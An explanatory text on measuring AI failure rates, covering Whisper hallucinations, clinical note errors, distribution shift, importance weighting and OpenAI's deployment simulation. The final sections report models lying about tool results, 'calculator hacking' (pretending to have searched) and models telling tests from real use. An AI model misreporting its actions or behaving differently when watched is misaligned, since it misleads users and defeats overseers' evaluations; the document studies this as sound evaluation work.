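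The word error rate can be higher for a less harmful invention than for a more harmful one. When one speaker said "Cinderella danced with the prince and…", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Adding four words to the speaker's six gives a word error rate of 67%. Another speaker used 20 words to describe a girl asking her father to fetch a pet down from a tree. Whisper added "The others sat next to her and fondled her." Those nine extra words give a word error rate of 45%.

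Koenecke and colleagues judged the text but did not follow up on whether it harmed anyone, so they found what safety engineers call hazards. How much harm invented text does depends on where the transcript goes. In a patient's record, a doctor would probably ignore "Thank you for watching!" but might believe an invented illness.

Later studies found very different rates, partly because they used different recordings:

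- **The same clips, later in 2023.** When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips again in December, Whisper still invented text for 12 of them.
- **Longer clips from the same archive.** Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services, using transcripts from October 2023. They found inventions in at least 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts and none in the others. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 involved speakers with aphasia.
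- **Difficult business calls.** Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, found that seven models, including three from Nvidia, invented text for 21% to 44% of clips. They had deliberately picked clips on which the models disagreed, so these are not everyday rates.
- **Clips with no speech.** One version of Whisper, large-v3, wrote something for 40.3% of such clips in an earlier test that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites. On another set, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9%, which they cut to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity.
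- **Standard English benchmarks.** *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports a rate of about 0.014%, or one clip in 7,000, for several newer models.

A speech therapy clinic could not rely on the last figure. Its patients pause often, and Koenecke and colleagues found that transcripts were more likely to contain invented text when a larger share of the clip was silence or background noise. The clinic would need to test a system on recordings of similar patients.

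A clinic could not rely on the word error rate to show which transcription services invent text. After Mei and colleagues allowed for differences between speakers and recordings, Whisper had a lower word error rate than the services from Amazon, Microsoft and AssemblyAI. A clinic that chose by this measure would have preferred Whisper to those three, even though their transcripts contained no invented text in the same test. Barański and colleagues also found invented text in transcripts with word error rates as low as about 6%.

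Teleki and colleagues therefore call for a separate "harmful hallucination rate". To calculate it, someone has to decide which inventions are harmful. Barański and colleagues used a language model for this, and it classified more than a quarter of each system's inventions as seriously distorting the meaning. Many of the others were single words or short phrases such as "okay" and "thank you".

### Common errors and dangerous errors

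Doctors can judge harm more directly when they know the patient. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 trial at the University of California, Davis, in which an AI system listened to appointments and drafted the notes. The doctors reviewed 356 of these drafts and rated each kind of error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They gave a 4 to a false statement that a patient had diabetes and a 0 to a mention of substance abuse advice that the doctor had never given.

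Inventions were less common than omissions, but doctors more often rated them dangerous. In 64 notes, the system left out something the doctor would have included, and in 41 it invented something. The doctors gave a 4 or 5 to inventions in nine notes and to omissions in seven. Overall, 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that the doctors considered a serious risk. The doctors had volunteered for the trial and each rated their own patients' notes, so other doctors might have given different scores.

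These ratings assume that nobody corrects the draft, but the actual harm depends partly on how carefully the doctor reads it. The system's supplier had editing records for 960 notes from the trial, and doctors had left 143 of them, about 15%, unchanged. Some of those 143 drafts presumably needed no changes, but any errors in the rest went into patients' records.

The unit of measurement can also make an error rate look better or worse. The system invented something in 11.5% of notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites another study of AI-written notes, by Asgari and colleagues, which found inventions in 1.47% of sentences. If those inventions were spread at random, an eight-sentence note would contain at least one about 11% of the time (1 − 0.9853⁸), which is close to the first system's rate per note.

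### The same advice for different people

A doctor rating a note knows which patient it is about, but most tests of general-purpose models don't include information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this information changes a safety score. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money, such as how to choose between paying off debt and investing. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, large debts, a chronic illness and little support from family or friends.

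Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both with and without a user's profile. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, which the scale describes as "safe". With a profile, the same answers scored 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users.

An average score could easily hide lower scores among more vulnerable users. If 90% of an app's users had low vulnerability and an average score of 5.5, and the other 10% had an average score of 3, the overall average would be 5.25. The app would look safe even though one user in ten was getting somewhat unsafe advice.

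Users can mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, so the researchers also tried adding up to five facts from the profile to the question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without seeing the profile.

The size of these gaps is uncertain. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human experts' scores, and its instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for the least vulnerable. As much as half of the two-point drop could therefore come from the instructions. The direction of the result is more convincing, since advice to invest spare cash is riskier for somebody who may need the money for rent next month.

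### People who never use the system

Kempermann and colleagues considered harm to the person asking the question, but errors can also harm other people. When a doctor uses an AI system to write notes, an error may lead to the wrong treatment for the patient. Mei and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that Nabla, a tool built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million medical visits. Derczynski and colleagues include "external groups" among the people at risk from a model's output, and note that these groups may not know that a text about them exists.

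Military use is an extreme case. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) examines the reuse of commercial general-purpose models for military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. It cites a proposal to use pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers recognise what is on a battlefield and find targets. It also reports that Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised software to turn public information into targeting reports automatically.

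If a photo app puts the wrong name on a face, the user can correct it in seconds. A similar mistake in a targeting system could kill someone who has never used the system and has no chance to correct it. Even when the system identifies a target correctly, the attack may kill people nearby.

Khlaaf and colleagues are also concerned about the people whose personal information is in the training data. Companies may have collected this information for advertising or search, but it can be useful for surveillance, and someone who posted family photographs years ago probably did not expect them to help train a military system. The researchers argue that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models and to remove personal data from the data used to train them.

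Khlaaf and colleagues' evidence on general-purpose models consists mainly of proposals and suppliers' claims, so it does not show how often such models make targeting errors. They say that three other AI systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, contributed to a high civilian death toll in Gaza. These were not general-purpose models, but Khlaaf and colleagues regard them as a precedent.

False alarms in a targeting system can kill civilians, and a risk assessment has to count that harm. An error rate from the model's commercial use cannot account for it, and most of it would fall on civilians rather than on the army that chooses the threshold for flagging a target.

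## Distribution shift: when test results no longer describe the deployed model

The bank and the email provider used the same model with the same error rate, and only the consequences of its errors differed. A new use usually changes the error rate too, because the inputs are different. The US standards institute NIST ran a competition for programs that read handwriting. Census workers wrote the training samples, but high-school students wrote the samples for the official test. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) reports that programs with error rates below 1% on writing like that in the training data did substantially worse on the official test.

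### Expected loss in testing and in use

Let X be an input, Y the right answer, f(X) the model's output and ℓ the loss function. P is the distribution of inputs and answers in the test, and Q is their distribution in actual use. The *expected loss* is the average penalty over many inputs:

tested loss = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

deployed loss = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 for anything else, the expected loss is the error rate. A risk assessment requires the deployed loss, but a test estimates the tested loss. Under *distribution shift*, meaning that P and Q differ, the two losses can differ too.

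Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. However, *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) points out that many shifts have no effect on a particular model's results and that some improve them.

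There are three standard types of shift, which come from two ways of writing the same probability. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models in the Presence of Student Concept Drift* (2025) sets them out:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability that each answer is right for a given input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input for a given answer.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for each input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when the images are darker but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

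In *label shift*, the frequency of each correct answer, P(Y), changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. For instance, fake accounts might become rarer without looking any different.

In *concept shift*, the inputs stay the same but the right answers, P(Y|X), change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A review containing that word would then count as praise instead of a complaint. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that other works call this concept drift or conditional shift.

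Several types of shift can occur together. If the housing charity offered its lease app to shopkeepers, the leases would be longer, a larger share would contain break clauses, and some clauses that are void in a home lease would be binding in a commercial one.

### The same classifier with fewer true cases

Label shift can make a good test result misleading even if the model handles each kind of input as well as before. The account-screening model had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose its supplier had tested it on 10,000 accounts, including 2,000 fakes, perhaps because a test with only a few fakes would give a poor estimate of sensitivity. The bank then uses it on 10,000 accounts, including 100 fakes. The model's *precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are fake.

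| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes caught | False alarms | Precision | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (test) | 1,800 | 400 | 1,800/2,200 = 82% | 6.0% |
| 1% (use) | 90 | 495 | 90/585 = 15% | 5.05% |

In the test, four flags in five were right. At the bank, more than five in six are wrong, although the overall error rate has fallen slightly. If π is the share of accounts that are fake, the general formula is

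precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.05(1 − π))

Model probabilities that were accurate when 20% of accounts were fake are also much too high when only 1% are. To correct a probability, the deployer converts it to odds and multiplies by the new odds of a fake (1 to 99) divided by the old odds (1 to 4), which is 4/99. For example, an account that the model puts at 96% has odds of 24 to 1. Multiplying by 4/99 gives odds of about 0.97 to 1, or a probability of 49%. An email provider that closed accounts above its 95% threshold would lock out about as many real customers as fakes among accounts with that 96% score. The correction is easy if the deployer knows the new share of fakes, but it works only if fakes still look the same. If fraudsters have changed their methods, the sensitivity will have changed too.

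### Reweighting the test results

An assessor can sometimes estimate the deployed loss without marking any new answers. Let p(x) be the share of the test made up of inputs of kind x, q(x) their share in use, and ℓ(x) the model's average loss on them. Then

deployed loss = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test, with each result multiplied by q(x)/p(x), a method called *importance weighting*. Suppose the lease app was tested mostly on short standard leases, but its users mostly have long ones.

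| Kind of lease | Share of test | Share in use | Weight q/p | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 2% |
| Long | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 8% |

The plain test average is 3.2%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 × 2% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 8%, or 6.2%. To calculate it, the charity only had to count how many of its users' leases are long. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmarks publish scores reweighted this way for a few typical settings.

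In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested importance sampling on language models that write code. They used results on one pool of about a thousand programming tasks to predict four CodeLlama models' average scores on another pool of about the same size. They set the weights by comparing the wording of the tasks. The predictions were off by 1.1 percentage points on average for a score that measures how closely the code resembles a reference solution. For the smallest model, they also predicted how often its code would pass the tests, and were off by about 2 points.

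Both of those pools contained programming tasks. Importance weighting needs this overlap because the weight q/p is undefined for any kind of input missing from the test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to meet fully across different subject areas or languages. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) imposes the same condition on its deployment-weighted scores.

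Suppose 10% of the app's users photograph handwritten leases, which the test did not include, and the app gets 40% of these wrong. Short leases now make up 27% of use and long ones 63%. The reweighted test gives an error rate of 0.27 × 2% + 0.63 × 8%, or 5.6%, but the true rate is 9.6%, because the handwritten leases add another 4 points. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the reweighted loss is always too low in such cases, as long as every loss is above zero, because the missing inputs contribute nothing to it. Scaling the weights up to cover the missing 10% would give 6.2%, but this assumes that handwritten leases are no harder than the others. The paper's solution uses a small sample with known answers from the new setting, and adds the loss on the missing kind of input separately.

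Inputs that are rare in the test cause a milder version of the problem. If 10 of 1,000 test leases are long but 70% of leases in deployment are, each long test lease gets a weight of 70, and a single error on one raises the estimated error rate by 7 percentage points. Shi and colleagues recommend treating extreme weights as a warning that the test and deployment settings overlap too little.

Cai and colleagues show the difference between rare and missing inputs with their employment model. They trained one version on data with too many people aged 25 or under, and it was right 69% of the time for the general population. Retraining it on the same data with suitable weights raised its accuracy to 80%. Another version, whose training data contained nobody over 25, was right 66% of the time. Weighting could not help, so they had to add data on older people, which raised accuracy to 73%.

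Reweighting also assumes that the right answers are known for a fair sample of each kind of input. This assumption fails if, say, a bank learns which accounts are fake only by checking the suspicious ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate a model when both the inputs and the availability of answers differ. The method still assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same.

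### A limit on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did not make that assumption. They proved a limit on how often a yes-or-no classifier, such as a spam filter, can be wrong in a new setting. They call the setting with known answers the source, S, and the new one the target, T. Apart from a term for sampling error, the limit for a filter h is

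ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the filter's error rate in the new setting.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate in the old one.
- ½d(S, T) measures how different the inputs are. Take any two filters of the same type and measure how often they disagree with each other in each setting. This term is the largest change in that rate for any pair. Nobody has to know which emails are really spam, because the comparison is only between filters.
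- λ is the lowest combined error that any single filter of this type could achieve, adding its error rates in the two settings together.

The proof compares h with the filter that has this lowest combined error, called h\*. Whenever the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate in the old setting is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). In the new setting, that rate can be at most ½d higher. h is wrong there only when h\* is also wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most ε_T(h\*) plus the disagreement rate. The two error rates of h\* add up to λ, which gives the limit.

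The last term, λ, grows when people in the two settings disagree about the right answers. Suppose two employees receive the same mix of email, so d is zero, and 15% of it is newsletters. One employee treats newsletters as spam and the other reads them. Any filter will be wrong about each newsletter for one of them, so λ is at least 15%. If the filter is wrong about 2% of the first employee's mail, the limit on its error rate for the second is at least 17%. A company that compared only the emails would find no difference and might expect the filter to work equally well for both.

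Ben-David and colleagues expected such disagreement to be small in practice. In their spam filter example, they assume that users generally agree about what spam is. This assumption is reasonable when adapting a filter to a new employee, but much riskier for a general-purpose model, because its next user may want a different task done with the same documents.

Reducing the difference between old and new inputs doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate on the new ones. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains an image model so that its internal representations of old and new satellite photographs are hard to tell apart. The model lost less accuracy from differences in the inputs, but more from changes in how those representations related to the right answers. Overall, it did no better on the new photographs than an ordinary model.

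The limit is hard to calculate for a real model. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring the last term usually requires at least some correct answers from the new setting. The sampling term, omitted above, is also very large for flexible models. It depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of classifier can fit. If the VC dimension were a million, the assessor would need about 670 million inputs from each setting before the sampling term alone fell below 100%, and a limit above 100% is useless. The formula is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating an error rate.

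Later researchers have tried to make the limit easier to use. A common measure of disagreement is the average difference between the two settings' right answers to the same input. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) point out that this measure is undefined if an input occurs in only one setting. They instead pair each input with a similar one from the other setting and compare the two right answers. Their limit followed the actual errors closely when they trained a model on 60 families of enzymes and tested it on 120 others, but it was much looser for images of objects in different artistic styles. Their method also needs right answers from the new setting and a figure for how sharply the model's output can change with its input. That figure is still hard to obtain for a whole transformer, the design behind most language models.

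### New inputs or a new standard

Concept shift is different from a change in the definition of an error. If a new law lengthens a tenant's notice period, the right answer changes, but a checker can still apply the rule that the summary must give the correct period. If the housing charity decides that summaries must mention pets, the rule changes, but the leases and their meaning stay the same. The assessor can measure the effect of a new rule separately.

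Let ℓ_old be the penalty under the test's definition of an error and ℓ_new the penalty under the definition that suits the new use. The gap between deployed and tested loss is then

E_Q[ℓ_new] − E_P[ℓ_old] = (E_Q[ℓ_old] − E_P[ℓ_old]) + (E_Q[ℓ_new] − E_Q[ℓ_old])

E_Q[ℓ_old] is the result of applying the old check to the new inputs. It appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

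Suppose a supplier tests a model on news articles and finds factual errors in 2% of its summaries. A law firm that wants to use the model for contracts applies the same check to 200 contract summaries, and 10 (5%) fail. Another 14 are accurate but leave out a clause that a client would need to know about. If these omissions also count as errors, 24 summaries (12%) fail.

| Inputs | What counts as an error | Error rate | Increase |
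|---|---|---|---|
| News | False statements | 2% | |
| Contracts | False statements | 5% | 3 points, from new inputs |
| Contracts | False statements or omitted clauses | 12% | 7 points, from the new standard |

The firm has to check each contract summary twice, but it learns where to look for improvements. Further training on contracts might reduce the 3 points from false statements. The 7 points from omissions may have a simpler remedy, such as a prompt that lists the clauses every summary must cover. If the firm had checked only for false statements, it would have concluded that the model did slightly worse on contracts and missed most of the problem.

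The split depends on which change is made first. The firm could have applied the new standard to the news summaries before moving to contracts. If 4% of those summaries had contained a false statement or left out something important, the new standard would account for 2 points and the new inputs for 8, still 10 in total. Omissions matter partly because contracts contain so many clauses that a client needs, so some of the gap comes from the inputs and the standard together. Checking the contracts under both standards assigns that shared part to the standard. This is usually more practical, since the firm has the contracts and may not have the supplier's news articles.

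These figures are rough because they come from only 200 contracts. Ten failures in 200 are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 9%, so the firm could not be sure that contracts had raised the rate of factual errors by as much as 3 points.

The increase from new inputs may have more than one cause. Cai and colleagues compare results on inputs that are common in both settings to separate the effect of different inputs from the effect of the same inputs having different right answers. They found that much of the employment model's drop in Maryland came from a change in how people's characteristics related to their chances of having a job. They had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. A new model that included education, still trained only on West Virginians, was right 70% of the time in Maryland. Social scientists have split differences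 between groups in a similar way since the 1970s, using the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition (*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, 2024).

### Models trained on other people's prompts

The inputs to a language model change whenever its users change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this with a method they call LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. From these they created 192 settings in which the training prompts and the evaluation prompts came from different periods, groups of users or places. In one setting, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo answered prompts from California.

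The researchers trained three open base models separately on each of 27 sets of prompts and answers, producing 81 models. They compared each one with an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts from the same source as the evaluation prompts. Both models answered 100 prompts per setting, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

On average, the models trained on other people's prompts lost 73% of these comparisons. This *loss rate* is easy to misread as a 73% drop in accuracy. It counts how often the oracle's answer was better, and a slightly worse answer counts the same as a useless one. The average also combines very different results:

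| What differed | Number of settings | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 64 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 56 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 72 | 88% | 1% |

Training on older prompts was only a small disadvantage on average, though the disadvantage grew with the length of the delay. This comparison was also less demanding, because the oracle's training data covered the earlier months as well as the latest one. The other two rows are harder to explain. On one of the researchers' measures, where 1 means that two sets of prompts are alike, different user groups scored 0.61 and different periods 0.54. The user groups' prompts were slightly more alike, yet the loss rate across user groups was twice the rate across periods, so something besides the size of the shift must have mattered. Part of the gap for places may come from language. The researchers kept only prompts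 classified as English, but one of their examples from Paris is in French.

The base models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters), and each was trained on at most 10,000 examples. The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' requests and then offers it to new customers. They are weak evidence about the largest models, whose developers fine-tune them on a much wider range of prompts.

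### Test material that is out of date

Inputs change even when the users stay the same. Thomas and colleagues grouped test questions by the date of the material behind them, such as a news article or a patent, and checked how well a model's score on older material predicted its score on newer material. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, the predictions became steadily worse as the age of the older material increased from one year to eight. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, 12-month-old results predicted the next month's score with more than twice the error of one-month-old results.

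Newer material can raise or lower a model's score depending on the task, so an assessor cannot account for it by subtracting a few points. In tests of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, both did worse on newer material when predicting which papers a scientific article cited, but better on it when answering questions about the news.

Most benchmarks combine old and new questions into one average. Thomas and colleagues found that the latest year's score alone predicted the next year's score with about a third less error than the average of all previous years. Methods that took dates into account also roughly halved the share of model choices that were more than 2 percentage points worse than the best available model.

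Whether a test result is out of date in this sense depends on the age of the test material, not the date of the test. If the housing charity tests a new model today on leases from 2015, the result is already out of date. The charity would learn more from a sample of leases that tenants have signed this year.

### When the training data cover almost everything

Much of this theory comes from models with narrow training data, such as census records from one state. A current general-purpose model has trained on trillions of words, probably including many leases and contracts, so one could object that very few ordinary documents are really new to it.

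*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* says that language models cope fairly well with mild changes in their inputs because their training data is extensive, but can fail abruptly when given another language or highly specialised jargon. Newer models probably cope even better, as o1's results on rare versions of tasks suggest. A law firm that switched a late-2026 model from news to contracts might find no increase in factual errors.

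But the objection compares the new use with the training data, whereas an error rate comes from a test. If the test contained only film reviews, it did not measure performance on leases, however many leases were in the training data. Broad training is a good reason to expect a low error rate on leases, but measuring that rate requires testing the model on leases.

Training data also cannot include text that nobody has written yet. Thomas and colleagues trained small language models, each on web text from a single year, and found that the models predicted text from nearby years best. They also predicted text from later years less well than text from earlier years. A model trained on many years of text should be less sensitive to dates, but GPT-5.6's scores still changed with the date of the material.

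Seegmiller and Preum argue that pretraining does not prevent the losses they measured. But all of their models were pretrained, so although they found that a gap remained, they could not measure how much larger it would have been without pretraining.

Broad training has even less effect on the other kinds of change. It cannot make fake accounts more common at the bank, and it does not teach the model that a client needs to know about every break clause. Even if the law firm's model made no more factual errors on contracts than on news, about 9% of its summaries would fail, assuming the same share of its accurate summaries still left out a clause.

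## Estimating failure rates from records of past use

Reweighting a test requires some knowledge of what people will ask the model to do. A company that already runs a popular chatbot has this information in its logs, so it can try a new model on past requests before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method at OpenAI. They call it *deployment simulation*.

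### Replaying old conversations

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into ChatGPT and asks about the notice period. After getting an answer, the tenant asks whether the lease allows a dog. The researchers would use this conversation as follows:

1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Suppose the sample includes the question about the dog.
2. They keep the conversation up to and including that question and delete the rest. The current model's answer about the notice period stays, but its answer about the dog goes.
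3. The candidate model, which the company has not yet released, answers the question about the dog.
4. An automated audit searches the candidate's answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. A grading model, with written instructions for each kind on the list, then counts how many answers contain it.
5. The researchers freeze the instructions and the resulting rates, which are their forecast.
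6. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

In the notation for expected loss, the old conversations approximate Q, the distribution of inputs the model receives in use, and each grader acts as a loss function.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were mainly about content OpenAI does not allow, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were about misleading the user, such as by lying about what a tool had returned.

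Only GPT-5.4 provided a blind test, because the researchers simulated the earlier releases after they had happened. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before its release. In April, when the model was already in use, they made the simulation more realistic and replaced the forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, which matters because a model may behave differently in a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how GPT-5.2 sorted records into tests and real use. The model classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

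### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's existing method used "challenging prompts", past requests that had led a model to misbehave. Such prompts are useful for stress-testing but far from typical. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation on categories of forbidden content whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

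Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the prompts gave no prediction. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap.

The simulation also forecasts actual rates. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better or worse than this:

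| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, whereas assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

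Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an improvement). The researchers point out that many rates barely changed, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat.

The simulation was closer than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison somewhat favors the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor in all 11 categories. A developer also cannot know before release which categories will change this much.

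### Errors from the simulation and from changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 again on conversations that people had with GPT-5.4 itself. This gives three rates for each category:

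- A is the simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2, which is the forecast.
- B is the simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.4.
- C is the actual rate for GPT-5.4.

The error in the forecast is then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A and B come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so A/B measures the effect of the changed conversations. B and C both use conversations from GPT-5.4, so B/C measures the effect of the simulated environment. If A, B and C were 4, 6 and 18 per 100,000, the changed conversations would have made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5 and the environment by a further factor of 3, for a total factor of 4.5. The two effects can also partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

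The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product. They have since fixed this software.

Tools are harder to simulate. An agent working on a company's code may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it uses may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and other records, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost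 as often as it would have by guessing.

The small effect of changed conversations is encouraging, but this result comes from successive models in one product, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the result does not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that Seegmiller and Preum also used. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations on each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with about 50% for guessing.

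This is a good result for data that was two or three years old, and WildChat even revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors in the six categories most closely related to tool use. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An outside auditor could use such data to get a rough idea of how a chatbot will behave, but would learn little about a coding agent.

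### When a sample contains no failures

If a sample contains no failures of the kind an assessor is worried about, the failure rate could still be above zero. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit for it. If n randomly sampled records contain no failures, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

To see why, let p be the true failure rate. The probability that n independent samples all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

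(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses would be less than 5%.

Suppose the housing charity checks summaries of 300 randomly chosen leases and finds no wrong notice periods. It can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1%. If 20,000 tenants use the app each year, up to 200 could still get a wrong summary.

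Doctors have used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They state it for samples of more than 30 patients.

The limit applies only to the uses the charity sampled. If none of the 300 leases were handwritten, the limit does not cover handwritten ones. The rule can also give a separate limit for each group, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 40 of the 300 leases were in Welsh, the limit for Welsh leases is 3/40, or 7.5%.

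Missed failures also weaken the limit. If the checker catches only half of the wrong notice periods, the 1% limit applies only to the errors caught, so the true rate could be as high as 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects whenever they report none.

Detecting very rare failures requires enormous samples. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure, and a 95% chance would require a sample of 30 million. Yet OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week used ChatGPT in spring 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 50 times a week. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure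 behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

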